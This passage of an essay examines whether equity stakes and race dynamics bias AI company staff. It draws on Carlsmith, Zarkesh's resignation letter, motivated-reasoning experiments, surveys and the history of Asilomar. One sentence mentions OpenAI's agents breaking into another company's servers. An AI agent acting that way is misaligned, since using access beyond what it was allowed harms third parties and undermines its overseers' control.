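Carlsmith was less sure of the fourth step than he wanted to be. He was wary of any case for Anthropic that relied on it making commercially crippling sacrifices. He thought a time might come when the company should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would do so. He also recognized that his new colleagues might change his opinions, though he did not want to rule out learning from them.

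This argument requires more than the one Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made in 1940. A British bomb could deter a German one just by existing, but a careful company's AI has no such direct effect on a careless rival's. The careful company has to influence its rivals or the government, or discover something that makes everyone's models safer. Carlsmith and Anthropic's critics are most likely to disagree about whether the company does enough of this to make up for the competition it adds.

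They may also disagree about whether others would have built it anyway. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Dario Amodei, then at the company, pressed it to build GPT-3, released in 2020, on a far larger scale than many colleagues thought sensible. Google's leaders rejected a proposal from their own head of research to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed course only after ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. If Hao is right, the race argument was weaker in 2019 than it looked to the people who acted on it. Some of the people who now cite the race as their reason to continue helped to start it. Carlsmith made his decision later, when several companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, so he could take the race as given.

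### Zarkesh's letter

In his farewell speech, Oppenheimer also agreed with colleagues who had thought that atomic weapons were less likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed them than if anyone else did. Many people at Anthropic, including Shaya Zarkesh, have held a similar belief about their company. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November, Zarkesh (2026) describes how that belief can keep people going after the evidence for it has weakened.

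Zarkesh does not doubt that Anthropic's founders were sincere and thinks the company selects altruistic people, but sees this as the source of the problem. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and safety compromises that help it stay ahead become easier to excuse. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for the company to risk falling behind.

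By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's strategy did change in that direction. At first its leaders were unsure whether to do any research that made models more capable. Later they wanted to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually they thought it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. They also withdrew a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. They could have had good reasons at each stage, since rivals were advancing and a company that falls far behind loses its influence. But a justification that can support opposite policies at different times does little to restrain a company.

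Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's reasoning gives its staff a motive to think badly of other people. The company justifies its speed partly by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more charitably employees judge Sam Altman or OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes, and the less comfortable they can feel about their own work. As rivals came to share many of Anthropic's worries, Zarkesh found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work done with pride had made the world worse. Zarkesh writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

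This is the pattern that Ziva Kunda described. But it is one person's account, and leaving can bias people too, because someone who has resigned has a motive to believe that resigning was right. Zarkesh had also spent three months talking to hundreds of people outside the company, including staff at its competitors, who may have had their own motives for thinking Anthropic too suspicious. The letter does praise Anthropic for its costly decisions, including the delay to its next model, which counts in Zarkesh's favour.

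Distrust can be justified even when people have a motive for it. The refugee physicists had strong emotional reasons to expect the worst of German science under Hitler, but their fear was still sensible in 1939. Likewise, OpenAI's agents did break into another company's servers. Zarkesh gives Anthropic's staff a reason to check their opinion of their rivals against evidence they did not select themselves.

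OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, known as perplexity loss, which show how fast the underlying models are improving. Companies normally guard these numbers closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an "olive branch" that could help the companies agree on a pace, but admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would benefit from its use. A suspicious reader at Anthropic could use that admission to dismiss the disclosure altogether.

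### What could bring the reasons to an end

Unlike the race argument in AI, each of the physicists' reasons for continuing depended on something that could happen on a particular day.

| Reason to carry on | What would remove it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany might use a bomb | Germany's defeat | Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, and work sped up |
| The United Nations' founders should know about the bomb | The founding of the United Nations | Delegates signed the charter on 26 June 1945, and work went on |
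| The physicists wanted to see if it worked | A test | Trinity succeeded on 16 July 1945, and the Army prepared to use the bomb |
| The bomb might shorten the war with Japan | Japan's defeat | Japan announced its surrender on 14 August 1945, and many scientists went back to universities |
| A less careful AI company might get there first | A binding agreement that rivals can verify | No such agreement exists |

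A wartime government could announce that the enemy had surrendered, and everyone would know the emergency was over, but no AI company can end a commercial race that way. If Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI's staff have a new reason to hurry, and when they release their next model, so do Anthropic's. Curiosity has no obvious end either, because each model raises new questions about the next.

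But an official ending may not be enough to stop the work. Germany's surrender was unambiguous, yet the scientists carried on because by then they had other reasons. Japan's surrender did coincide with a real change, and Wilson, for example, gave up his security clearance. By that time, however, the test had satisfied the scientists' curiosity, Hiroshima had horrified many of them, and universities wanted them back, so it is impossible to tell how much the end of the war would have changed by itself.

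Governments also run races that have no end date. When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials had a new reason to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee thought Soviet weapons work largely copied American work, so the United States would do better not to set the pace. Zarkesh similarly complains that Anthropic has sped up its American competitors by pushing ahead, and its Chinese competitors because they train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. By 1954 Oppenheimer had lost confidence in his argument, and said the United States probably could not have kept the Soviets from getting the hydrogen bomb. The contrast is therefore more between a war and a lasting rivalry than between a government and a business.

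A verified agreement among AI companies could let their staff know what rival companies are doing instead of guessing, as Alsos let Goudsmit know about the German project. The physicists' record suggests that such knowledge may not be enough to change what people do. Rotblat left Los Alamos after the news about Germany because he had come for one reason and knew what would remove it. Most of his colleagues had either never settled what would remove their own reason or found a new one in time. Carlsmith wrote that if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave. He named one fairly definite test, whether he could still write freely in public, but he was much less specific about what he would have to learn about the AI race.

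## Does a financial stake change what people believe?

When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he recognised that his new colleagues might change his opinions. Owning shares in a company might change them too. But when a shareholder judges the company's work acceptable, there are three possible explanations, and they look alike from outside:

- The stake affected how they weighed the evidence, and they sincerely believe the work is acceptable.
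- They are as worried as ever, but say otherwise because honesty would cost them money.
- They thought the work was acceptable before they had a stake, and joined partly for that reason.

An experimenter with enough money could tell these apart.

| Experiment | If stakes change beliefs | If stakes change only what people say | If believers choose to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people stakes at random | Private opinions shift | Only public statements shift | Nothing shifts |
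| Pay people to answer accurately in private | Answers still favour the stake | Answers no longer favour the stake | Answers still favour the company |
| Take the stakes away | Opinions may or may not shift back | People speak more freely | Nothing shifts |

Nobody seems to have tested whether a financial stake changes what AI researchers believe. The best evidence comes from students, investors, doctors and office workers, most of whom had far smaller stakes.

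### People assigned a side in a lawsuit

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments using a case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Two volunteers read the same 27 pages of testimony, took opposite sides and tried to settle. If they failed, they got the decision of a real judge, who had read the same pages and awarded $30,560. Before negotiating, each volunteer guessed the judge's award. In a 1995 version described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the volunteers, and a guess within $5,000 of the award earned another $1.

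When pairs learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', and 28% of these pairs failed to settle. The other pairs guessed before learning their sides, so the gap of about $6,900 between their guesses must have been due to chance. Of these pairs, 6% failed to settle.

The experimenters assigned the sides at random, so the volunteers had not chosen the side they already favoured. The bonus also gave them a small reason to guess honestly. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that people were evaluating the information selectively. Autor explains that the order was changed because people can read evidence in a biased way more easily than they can revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. If that also holds for AI, a researcher who studied the dangers carefully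 before being offered shares should be harder to sway than one who first thinks about the dangers as an employee.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias. They assigned sides to 98 business students and asked the students in about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
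|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Plaintiffs read in their instructions that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants read the opposite, so some students may just have followed that suggestion. But the researchers had earlier told people about the bias without asking for a list, and it made no difference. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Reading about motivated reasoning may not protect an AI researcher either.

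### Do they believe their own answers?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared what people with a conflict of interest said in public with what they judged in private, when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The two matched, which suggests that the participants believed their own biased assessments, rather than exaggerating to stay in role as someone playing a plaintiff might. One possible reason is that people more easily recall arguments they have made for one side. An auditor who wins a client by explaining how she can help its business succeed may remember those reasons when she later has to judge whether the business will survive.

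Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel, then give up the role and predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had represented, even with a substantial payment for accuracy. Engel and Glockner also describe an experiment by Dan Simon and colleagues in which people investigated a university cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. The roles biased their judgments even though everyone had been told to be fair and objective. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned sides to 468 law students at 12 American law schools, note that earlier studies had also found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among practising lawyers.

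All these people had a side to argue for as well as money to gain. The economist Guy Mayraz tested the effect of money alone in an experiment he reported in 2011. He showed people a chart of an asset's past price and paid them for predicting its later price accurately. He also promised some people more money if the price turned out high, and others more if it turned out low. Those who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one, although a cautious person would have leaned the other way to collect at least one of the two payments.

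Kai Barron, another economist, found no such bias in a study published in 2021. His participants received good and bad news about their chances of winning money, and they gave the two roughly equal weight. On average, their estimates came close to what the laws of probability require. The two results may differ because Barron's participants knew how reliable each piece of news was, whereas a price chart leaves much more to interpretation. That would fit Ziva Kunda's view that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can make a plausible case for it. Like the price chart, forecasts of catastrophe from AI leave much to interpretation.

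### Israelis who traded shares

Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo recruited Israelis shortly before the 2015 election, gave most of them real investments, and measured their political views (Andrews 2018, *A New Kind of Peace Studies*). Each investor got up to $100 to trade with. About 400 started with Israeli shares, a similar number started with Palestinian shares, and 200 more could put their money into an index fund. The researchers encouraged the investors to trade every week for seven weeks. About 300 other people answered the same surveys without investing.

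The investors became about 5 percentage points more likely to vote for opposition parties that favoured peace talks, and about 5 points less likely to vote for Benjamin Netanyahu's harder-line Likud. They were also more willing to make concessions to the Palestinians, and the difference in attitudes was still visible a year later.

Jha and Shayo doubt that people were voting for financial gain. The holdings were too small to matter, and investors who had to give up all their shares before the election still leaned towards peace. Jha thinks that owning shares led people to follow the news and notice that prices rose when peace talks looked likely and fell when they collapsed. The largest shifts were among people who had never traded before.

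The experiment is good evidence that a stake can change opinions but weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because the investors may have learned something true about the cost of conflict. AI researchers already follow their field closely, so they probably have less to learn from owning shares. Shares could still shift their attention, for example to a rival's latest product or the company's sales.

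The year-long effect in the Israeli study also suggests that wealth may not always free people to dissent. If owning shares had weakened a researcher's doubts, selling the shares might not bring those doubts back.

Yotam Margalit and Shayo later ran a similar experiment in England, published in 2021, in which they assigned people to invest in shares for six weeks. These investors moved to the right on questions such as personal responsibility and equality, apparently because they became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less. Owning shares might likewise make an AI researcher more comfortable with leaving the technology to private companies, without changing the researcher's estimate of its danger.

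### Doctors with ties to drug companies

Doctors are a closer match for AI researchers than students are, because they make judgments within their own expertise. A 2020 review by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*, combined 21 studies of treatment guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and research summaries. Documents whose authors had financial ties to a company were 1.26 times as likely to recommend its drug or device. For each type of document separately, the data were also compatible with no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive.

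In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined how expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted on new drugs between 1997 and 2011. An adviser typically had about a 52% chance of voting for a drug. The chance was about 63% for advisers with financial ties to the drug's maker but not to its competitors. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such increase.

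If the same holds in AI, an employee with shares in only one company should be more inclined to favour that company than someone with shares in several. This is relevant to people like Jacob Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares when he moved to Anthropic. But someone with shares in every leading company still has an interest in the industry carrying on, and we can't tell from Pham-Kanter's comparison how that interest affects their judgment of the industry as a whole.

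Neither study used random assignment. Companies prefer to hire doctors who already think well of their drugs, and enthusiastic doctors are more likely to accept. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to selection, but these figures don't show how much.

### Stock options and whistleblowers

Accounting fraud is useful for studying silence because employees who know about it have a fact to report, not just an opinion. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied 663 companies that faced lawsuits between 1996 and 2011 over alleged misreporting. According to Fortune (2017), these companies issued 14% more options to employees while they were allegedly misreporting. The options averaged 2.49% of the company's shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies that weren't accused.

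Among the misreporting firms, those that granted employees more stock options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. Call and colleagues think managers had an incentive to use options to discourage employees from blowing the whistle. An employee with options gains from an inflated share price and loses when the misreporting is exposed.

Sloan, in a discussion published alongside the study, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and in several respects puzzling. Other explanations are possible. Options are an attractive way to pay people when the share price is rising, and false accounts can make it rise. Most of the employees who received options presumably knew nothing about the fraud and so had nothing to report.

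Employee shareholding may also bring more scrutiny. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) found signs that the people who monitor a company's accounts pay closer attention when its ordinary staff receive large equity grants.

The terms of the shares may also matter. An owner who has to hold them for years should want to stop a fraud before it grows, so long-term shares could encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a paper submitted to an accounting conference, makes this argument but also cites studies suggesting that options and freely sellable shares have the opposite effect. At an AI company, an employee who expects to hold shares for a decade has more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company years from now than one whose lock-up ends in the spring.

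Call and colleagues' findings, even if correct, are about what people report rather than what they believe. An accountant who keeps quiet about a false invoice still knows it is false. An AI researcher with doubts about the future has no such fact to hide and might lose the doubts instead of keeping quiet about them, which would be harder to fix with a whistleblower law.

### Bets by Google employees

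Google's internal betting markets came closer to measuring what technology workers believe. Employees bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time, and could win prizes for being right. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz analysed the bets in a 2009 paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. They found that the prices were too optimistic about Google on average, and more so on days when its share price was rising.

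People who bet on good news when bad news would have won them a prize were probably sincere. But newly hired employees were among the most optimistic, and they had had little time for shares to vest, so their optimism more likely came from selection or inexperience. The link between optimism and the share price is what one would expect if people's stakes affected their beliefs, but a rising share price can also put people in a good mood or reflect real good news.

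### What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys show large differences in opinion between people inside and outside the industry. Wiblin's 2025 interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, describes the gap between AI experts' optimism and the public's apprehension as "night and day". In Pew's April 2025 report, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

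Pew also compared university and company experts' confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company, or owning part of one, could make people trust companies more. But the difference could also arise because people who distrust companies stay at universities, and some company experts may know about precautions that outsiders can't see.

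There is less evidence on whether a financial stake changes estimates of the risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts surveys people in universities and industry who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those headline figures combine people with large shareholdings and people with none, so they don't measure the effect of a stake.

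Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations of AI with the public's in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026). Of the staff who answered, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

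*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes the methods. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults online in August 2026 and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own employees the same month and received 1,334 responses from all departments, about a quarter of the company. It did not weight them. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff did not have that option but could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated its survey in September, the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

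Selection could account for the whole gap in answers to the Nobel question. Of every 100 adults who gave an answer, 39 expected such a discovery and 61 did not. If the 39 were each about 16 times as likely as the others to end up working at Anthropic, 91% of its staff would expect the discovery without anyone having changed their mind. That multiple is large but not absurd for a company that hires people who have spent years on AI and mostly want to work on it.

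Staff may also know more about AI. They use the company's models every day, and 59% of them said that a task suited to AI took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues' results seem to reflect a difference in experience with the technology more than a difference in how people reason about it.

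A financial stake might add to this, because a company that can make Nobel-level discoveries is worth more than one that can't. But the survey compared employees with outsiders, and the useful comparison would be between employees with large and small holdings. At Anthropic, two people can do the same job and have very different stakes because one joined a year earlier. If employees with larger stakes were consistently less worried about the risks, after allowing for age and experience, that would be evidence that a stake affects beliefs. It would be better still to survey the same people before they accept an offer, after their shares vest and after they sell.

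### Shareholders who say the work could be catastrophic

Many people with shares in AI companies openly say that their work might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the chance at more than 10%, which is difficult to explain as wishful thinking. If money changed their beliefs, one might expect them to lose this one first, since few beliefs are more inconvenient for someone building the technology.

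Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A prospectus is a poor guide to what anybody at the company believes, because American companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk they can think of. Investors may sue over one they left out. Hubinger's number is better evidence, since there was no such legal reason to give it.

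According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Unusually, then, these people were worried about AI before they had any shares. They are still worried, so having a stake did not eliminate their concern. It may have reduced it, but nobody outside can tell, because nobody outside knows what the same people would think if they had stayed at universities.

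The company may also have selected people for what they were willing to say. According to Mills, the job candidate who admitted that they would be unhappy if the stock fell to zero also said that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Later candidates can read that post and prepare a better answer. Earnest talk about the company's mission is therefore weaker evidence of what newer employees believe than it was for early ones.

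Even so, the objection refutes the simple claim that owning shares makes people think their work is safe. Too many shareholders say it is unsafe, and some have damaged their employer's reputation by saying so. If owning shares affects what people at these companies believe, it probably affects some other belief.

### From "this is dangerous" to "we should build it"

An Anthropic employee can accept that AI may be catastrophic and keep both the job and the shares, provided they also think the company should be among those building it. The value of the shares depends far more on the second belief. Investors valued Anthropic so highly at its listing because they expected it to remain a leading developer. It could do so even if its staff were worried about AI, but not if they thought the company should stop building it.

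Amodei defended this second belief in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He wrote that the forces behind this strategy are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and that he had learned this repeatedly.

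Calvin had listed Anthropic decisions that looked to him like ordinary racing, including making deals for $500 billion of computing power, spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and withdrawing its commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei answered with decisions that had cost Anthropic money. It had backed California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, built strong safeguards against bioweapons, delayed its Mythos model, refused the Department of War's terms, and declined to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases the company had little choice for other reasons.

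The list is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for safety. It doesn't settle whether their financial stakes affect their thinking about the frontier, because Anthropic was still at the frontier after every one of these sacrifices. People would behave this way if they sincerely held a correct theory, but also if their interests had biased their judgment about the frontier and nothing else.

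Three things make the second belief more suspect than the first. First, the money depends on it and the evidence is thin enough to argue either way, and bias appeared in the experiments under those conditions. Second, the belief has moved towards the company's interests, if Shaya Zarkesh is right that Anthropic at first avoided pushing the frontier and later came to favour it. Third, the difference Pew found between university and company experts concerned trust in companies, which is close to the question of who should build AI.

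Some informed outsiders do not share Amodei's conclusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, Coxon among them, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. These critics agree with Anthropic's staff about the danger but disagree about what to do about it. They aren't a neutral sample either, since Adler now helps to set safety benchmarks for AI companies and the protesters were there to oppose Anthropic.

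The belief also has respectable arguments behind it. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then plans to use its lead to make that AI safe. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed, but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23's main practical doubt is about the lead, which they expect to be less than a month. How long the lead will be is a factual question, and someone with no shares could answer it either way.

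People can reason like this without owning shares. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls went from thinking that an atomic bomb would be terrible to thinking that Britain should have one, though neither stood to make a fortune from it. Oppenheimer's colleagues thought that atomic weapons were safer in American hands. Fear, patriotism and curiosity were enough to make many physicists go ahead despite their own warnings, so the same reasoning at an AI company does not prove that equity caused it. Equity does add a personal loss for anyone who later decides that the reasoning was wrong.

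The lawsuit experiments suggest a simple precaution. Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case helped, but telling them about their bias did not. AI companies could ask staff to write the best argument for dropping out of the AI race and to name the evidence that would persuade them. This exercise would work best before people receive a job offer, when they have no shares to lose.

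## What happened when biologists moved from public pay to company shares?

Molecular biologists argued about the dangers of their work before most of them had a financial stake in it. In 1974 leading researchers in genetic engineering asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and by the mid-1980s many professors in the field had ties to companies. The science and many of the scientists were the same, and no war or military command was involved. This case comes closest to a before-and-after test of how company money affects scientists' caution, though other things changed too.

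### The experiment that Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan on a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and suspended the work.

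Mertz had already decided to stop. She too thought of the atomic bomb, and she did not want to risk creating something that killed a million people, however small the chance. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that in 1972 she helped discover a much easier way of joining DNA, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene. She destroyed the material instead, and after her doctorate she left for England and other research. Scientists who later used the method received the patents.

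Pollack said he "could afford to be worried" because his own research did not depend on the technique (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). If he had needed it, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Berg and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, both noticed that scientists saw risks in other people's experiments more readily than in their own, so their careers were enough to bias them even before they held shares.

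### The pause and the conference

In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed that bacteria could copy DNA they had spliced together. They then did the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Other biologists were alarmed at how easy splicing DNA had become, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks.

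In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The letter also urged caution in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. Boyer and Cohen both signed it. The letter had no legal force, yet Grace found that everyone observed the pause, including scientists who disagreed with it.

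About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Scientists would use secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and would keep postponing the most hazardous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations, but only scientists with public funding had to follow them.

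The scientists had motives besides public safety. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned that if they could not agree, someone else would decide for them. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that they could be liable for any harm they caused. Berg thought this session changed the outcome dramatically. The organisers also kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out some of the gravest uses of the technology.

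### A patent application during the pause

The biologists agreed to this restraint before most of the money arrived, but some of them were already thinking about it.

| Year | Safety | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | July: biologists call for a pause | June: Cohen reports the invention to Stanford's licensing office; November: Stanford applies for a patent |
| 1975 | February: Asilomar ends the pause and sets conditions | March: the patent office provisionally allows most claims to the method |
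| 1976 | June: the NIH issues guidelines | April: Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech |
| 1977 | Congress considers bills to regulate the research | December: Genentech announces that bacteria have made a human hormone |
| 1978 | Late in the year, the NIH begins to relax its guidelines | September: Genentech makes human insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly signs a contract |

Cohen had therefore started the patent process a month before he signed the public call for a pause. He said he would gain nothing personally and that the university, not private business, should benefit from publicly funded research. Stanford also argued that a patent would let it withhold licences from anyone who ignored the safety rules. The government had likewise used patents to control the atomic bomb, but in this case the owner would also earn licence fees. (The patents eventually brought the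 two universities about $255 million.)

Berg knew about the patent application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most people at Asilomar did not know about it. Robert Helling, a collaborator whom the patent did not name as an inventor, tried to discuss it with Cohen there and recalled that Cohen refused.

### The race for insulin

Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech with Boyer. The company raised $100,000 in 1976 and at first spent it on research in Boyer's university laboratory. Other groups at UCSF and Harvard were also trying to clone the gene for insulin, which would be worth a great deal to whoever could manufacture it.

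Early in 1977 a UCSF researcher cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi describes this as a mistake, but the scientists kept working with the clones after discovering it and destroyed them only later. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". One UCSF microbiologist blamed capitalism for souring relations between colleagues. But these were university researchers, who wanted to be first for their reputations as well as for any patent.

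Genentech lawfully avoided the strict containment that the NIH guidelines required for natural human DNA by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. According to Berg, companies in general followed the guidelines more carefully than almost any university, because they could afford better laboratories and feared that their neighbours would picket them if they were caught ignoring the rules. Berg may have been biased, since he helped to start a biotechnology company, but his explanation is plausible. A company that fears bad publicity has a commercial reason to be careful, at least about dangers that the public can see.

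Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980. The price more than doubled within an hour, and Boyer, who was still a professor, had a stake worth tens of millions of dollars.

### How common did company ties become?

Harvard considered becoming a part-owner of a biotechnology company that year. Its faculty and other universities objected, and in November its president decided against it, according to the Congressional Research Service (1981). Individual professors could make their own arrangements.

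In 1991, Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist of science, and two colleagues published a count of academics who had advised, managed or owned a substantial part of a biotechnology company in the second half of the 1980s. At least 37% of the National Academy of Sciences' members in biomedical science and genetics had such a tie, as did almost a third of MIT's biology department. The true figures were probably higher, because professors did not always disclose their ties. Companies most wanted the most eminent scientists, so the 37% does not describe biologists in general.

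Companies also paid for university research. Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues, in *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology*, found that nearly half of biotechnology firms did so in 1984, and that industry may have supplied as much as a quarter of the field's university research funding. A companion study, *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology*, found that professors with industry funding were much more likely than others in the field to say that their work had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had affected their choice of projects. The study could not establish that the funding caused these differences, because companies may have picked professors who already thought commercially.

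Industry also supported younger scientists. Powledge's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* reported that just over a third of almost 700 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in a 1985 survey had such support. Most of those surveyed thought its benefits outweighed the risks.

### Why did support for regulation weaken?

By the early 1980s most of the controls had gone. The historian Susan Wright doubts that the evidence was the main reason. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) she argues that social interests, including those of national governments, settled the issues, rather than "the resolution of technical problems". In her account, as the promise of an industry grew, people who had asked how to prevent an accident began to ask how to keep rules from holding back research and investment.

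Berg said even more bluntly that Congress lost interest in banning the research because of "money." He thought that the founding of Genentech and its first share issue had made the difference. The dates fit only part of this explanation, because the bills of 1977 and 1978 had failed, and the NIH had begun to relax its guidelines, almost two years before Genentech sold shares to the public. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* dates the "cloning gold rush" to between 1979 and 1982. If money weakened support for regulation in 1978, it was mostly through the profits people expected to make.

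There is a good case that the scientists were simply reassured. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium that picked up a natural human gene was unlikely to make anything from it. NIH researchers also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. Grace concludes that the dangers discussed at Asilomar were almost non-existent, though experts disagree about whether scientists could have known that in 1975.

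The microbiologist Roy Curtiss seems to have changed his mind because of evidence. He had been among the most cautious scientists and had spent many months developing a weakened strain of *E. coli*. In April 1977 he told the director of the NIH that he no longer thought experiments with the standard laboratory strains were dangerous. Watson changed his mind much sooner. He signed the 1974 letter but opposed any regulation by the time of Asilomar, before Genentech existed and before most of the reassuring results came in.

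Many scientists also wanted to keep legislators out of their laboratories. In 1975 this gave them a reason to sound careful, because self-restraint might persuade Congress to leave them alone, but once Congress was considering bills, they had a reason to sound confident. In 1986 Wright published an analysis of the records of a closed 1976 meeting on the hazards, where one participant had described the task as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". She argued that the experts then concentrated on whether the weakened bacteria could cause an epidemic and gave less attention to other dangers, such as those to laboratory workers.

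These explanations are compatible, and one scientist could have had all three reasons. Different evidence would help to separate them.

| Possible reason for the change | What would support it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring results | Scientists with and without company ties relaxed at about the same time, after the results | Individual cases, such as Curtiss; Watson is a counterexample |
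| Wish to avoid legislation | Scientists sounded more confident in public than in private while the bills were pending | Records of some closed meetings |
| Company money | Scientists who acquired ties relaxed more than colleagues who did not | Counts of ties, but without the same people's views on the danger |

A historian could try to fill the gap in the last row. MIT interviewed many of the participants in the mid-1970s, when few of them had company ties, and their later letters and testimony often survive. Matching these records to Krimsky's data would show whether the people who later joined companies were less worried to begin with.

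### Could they speak more freely in 1975?

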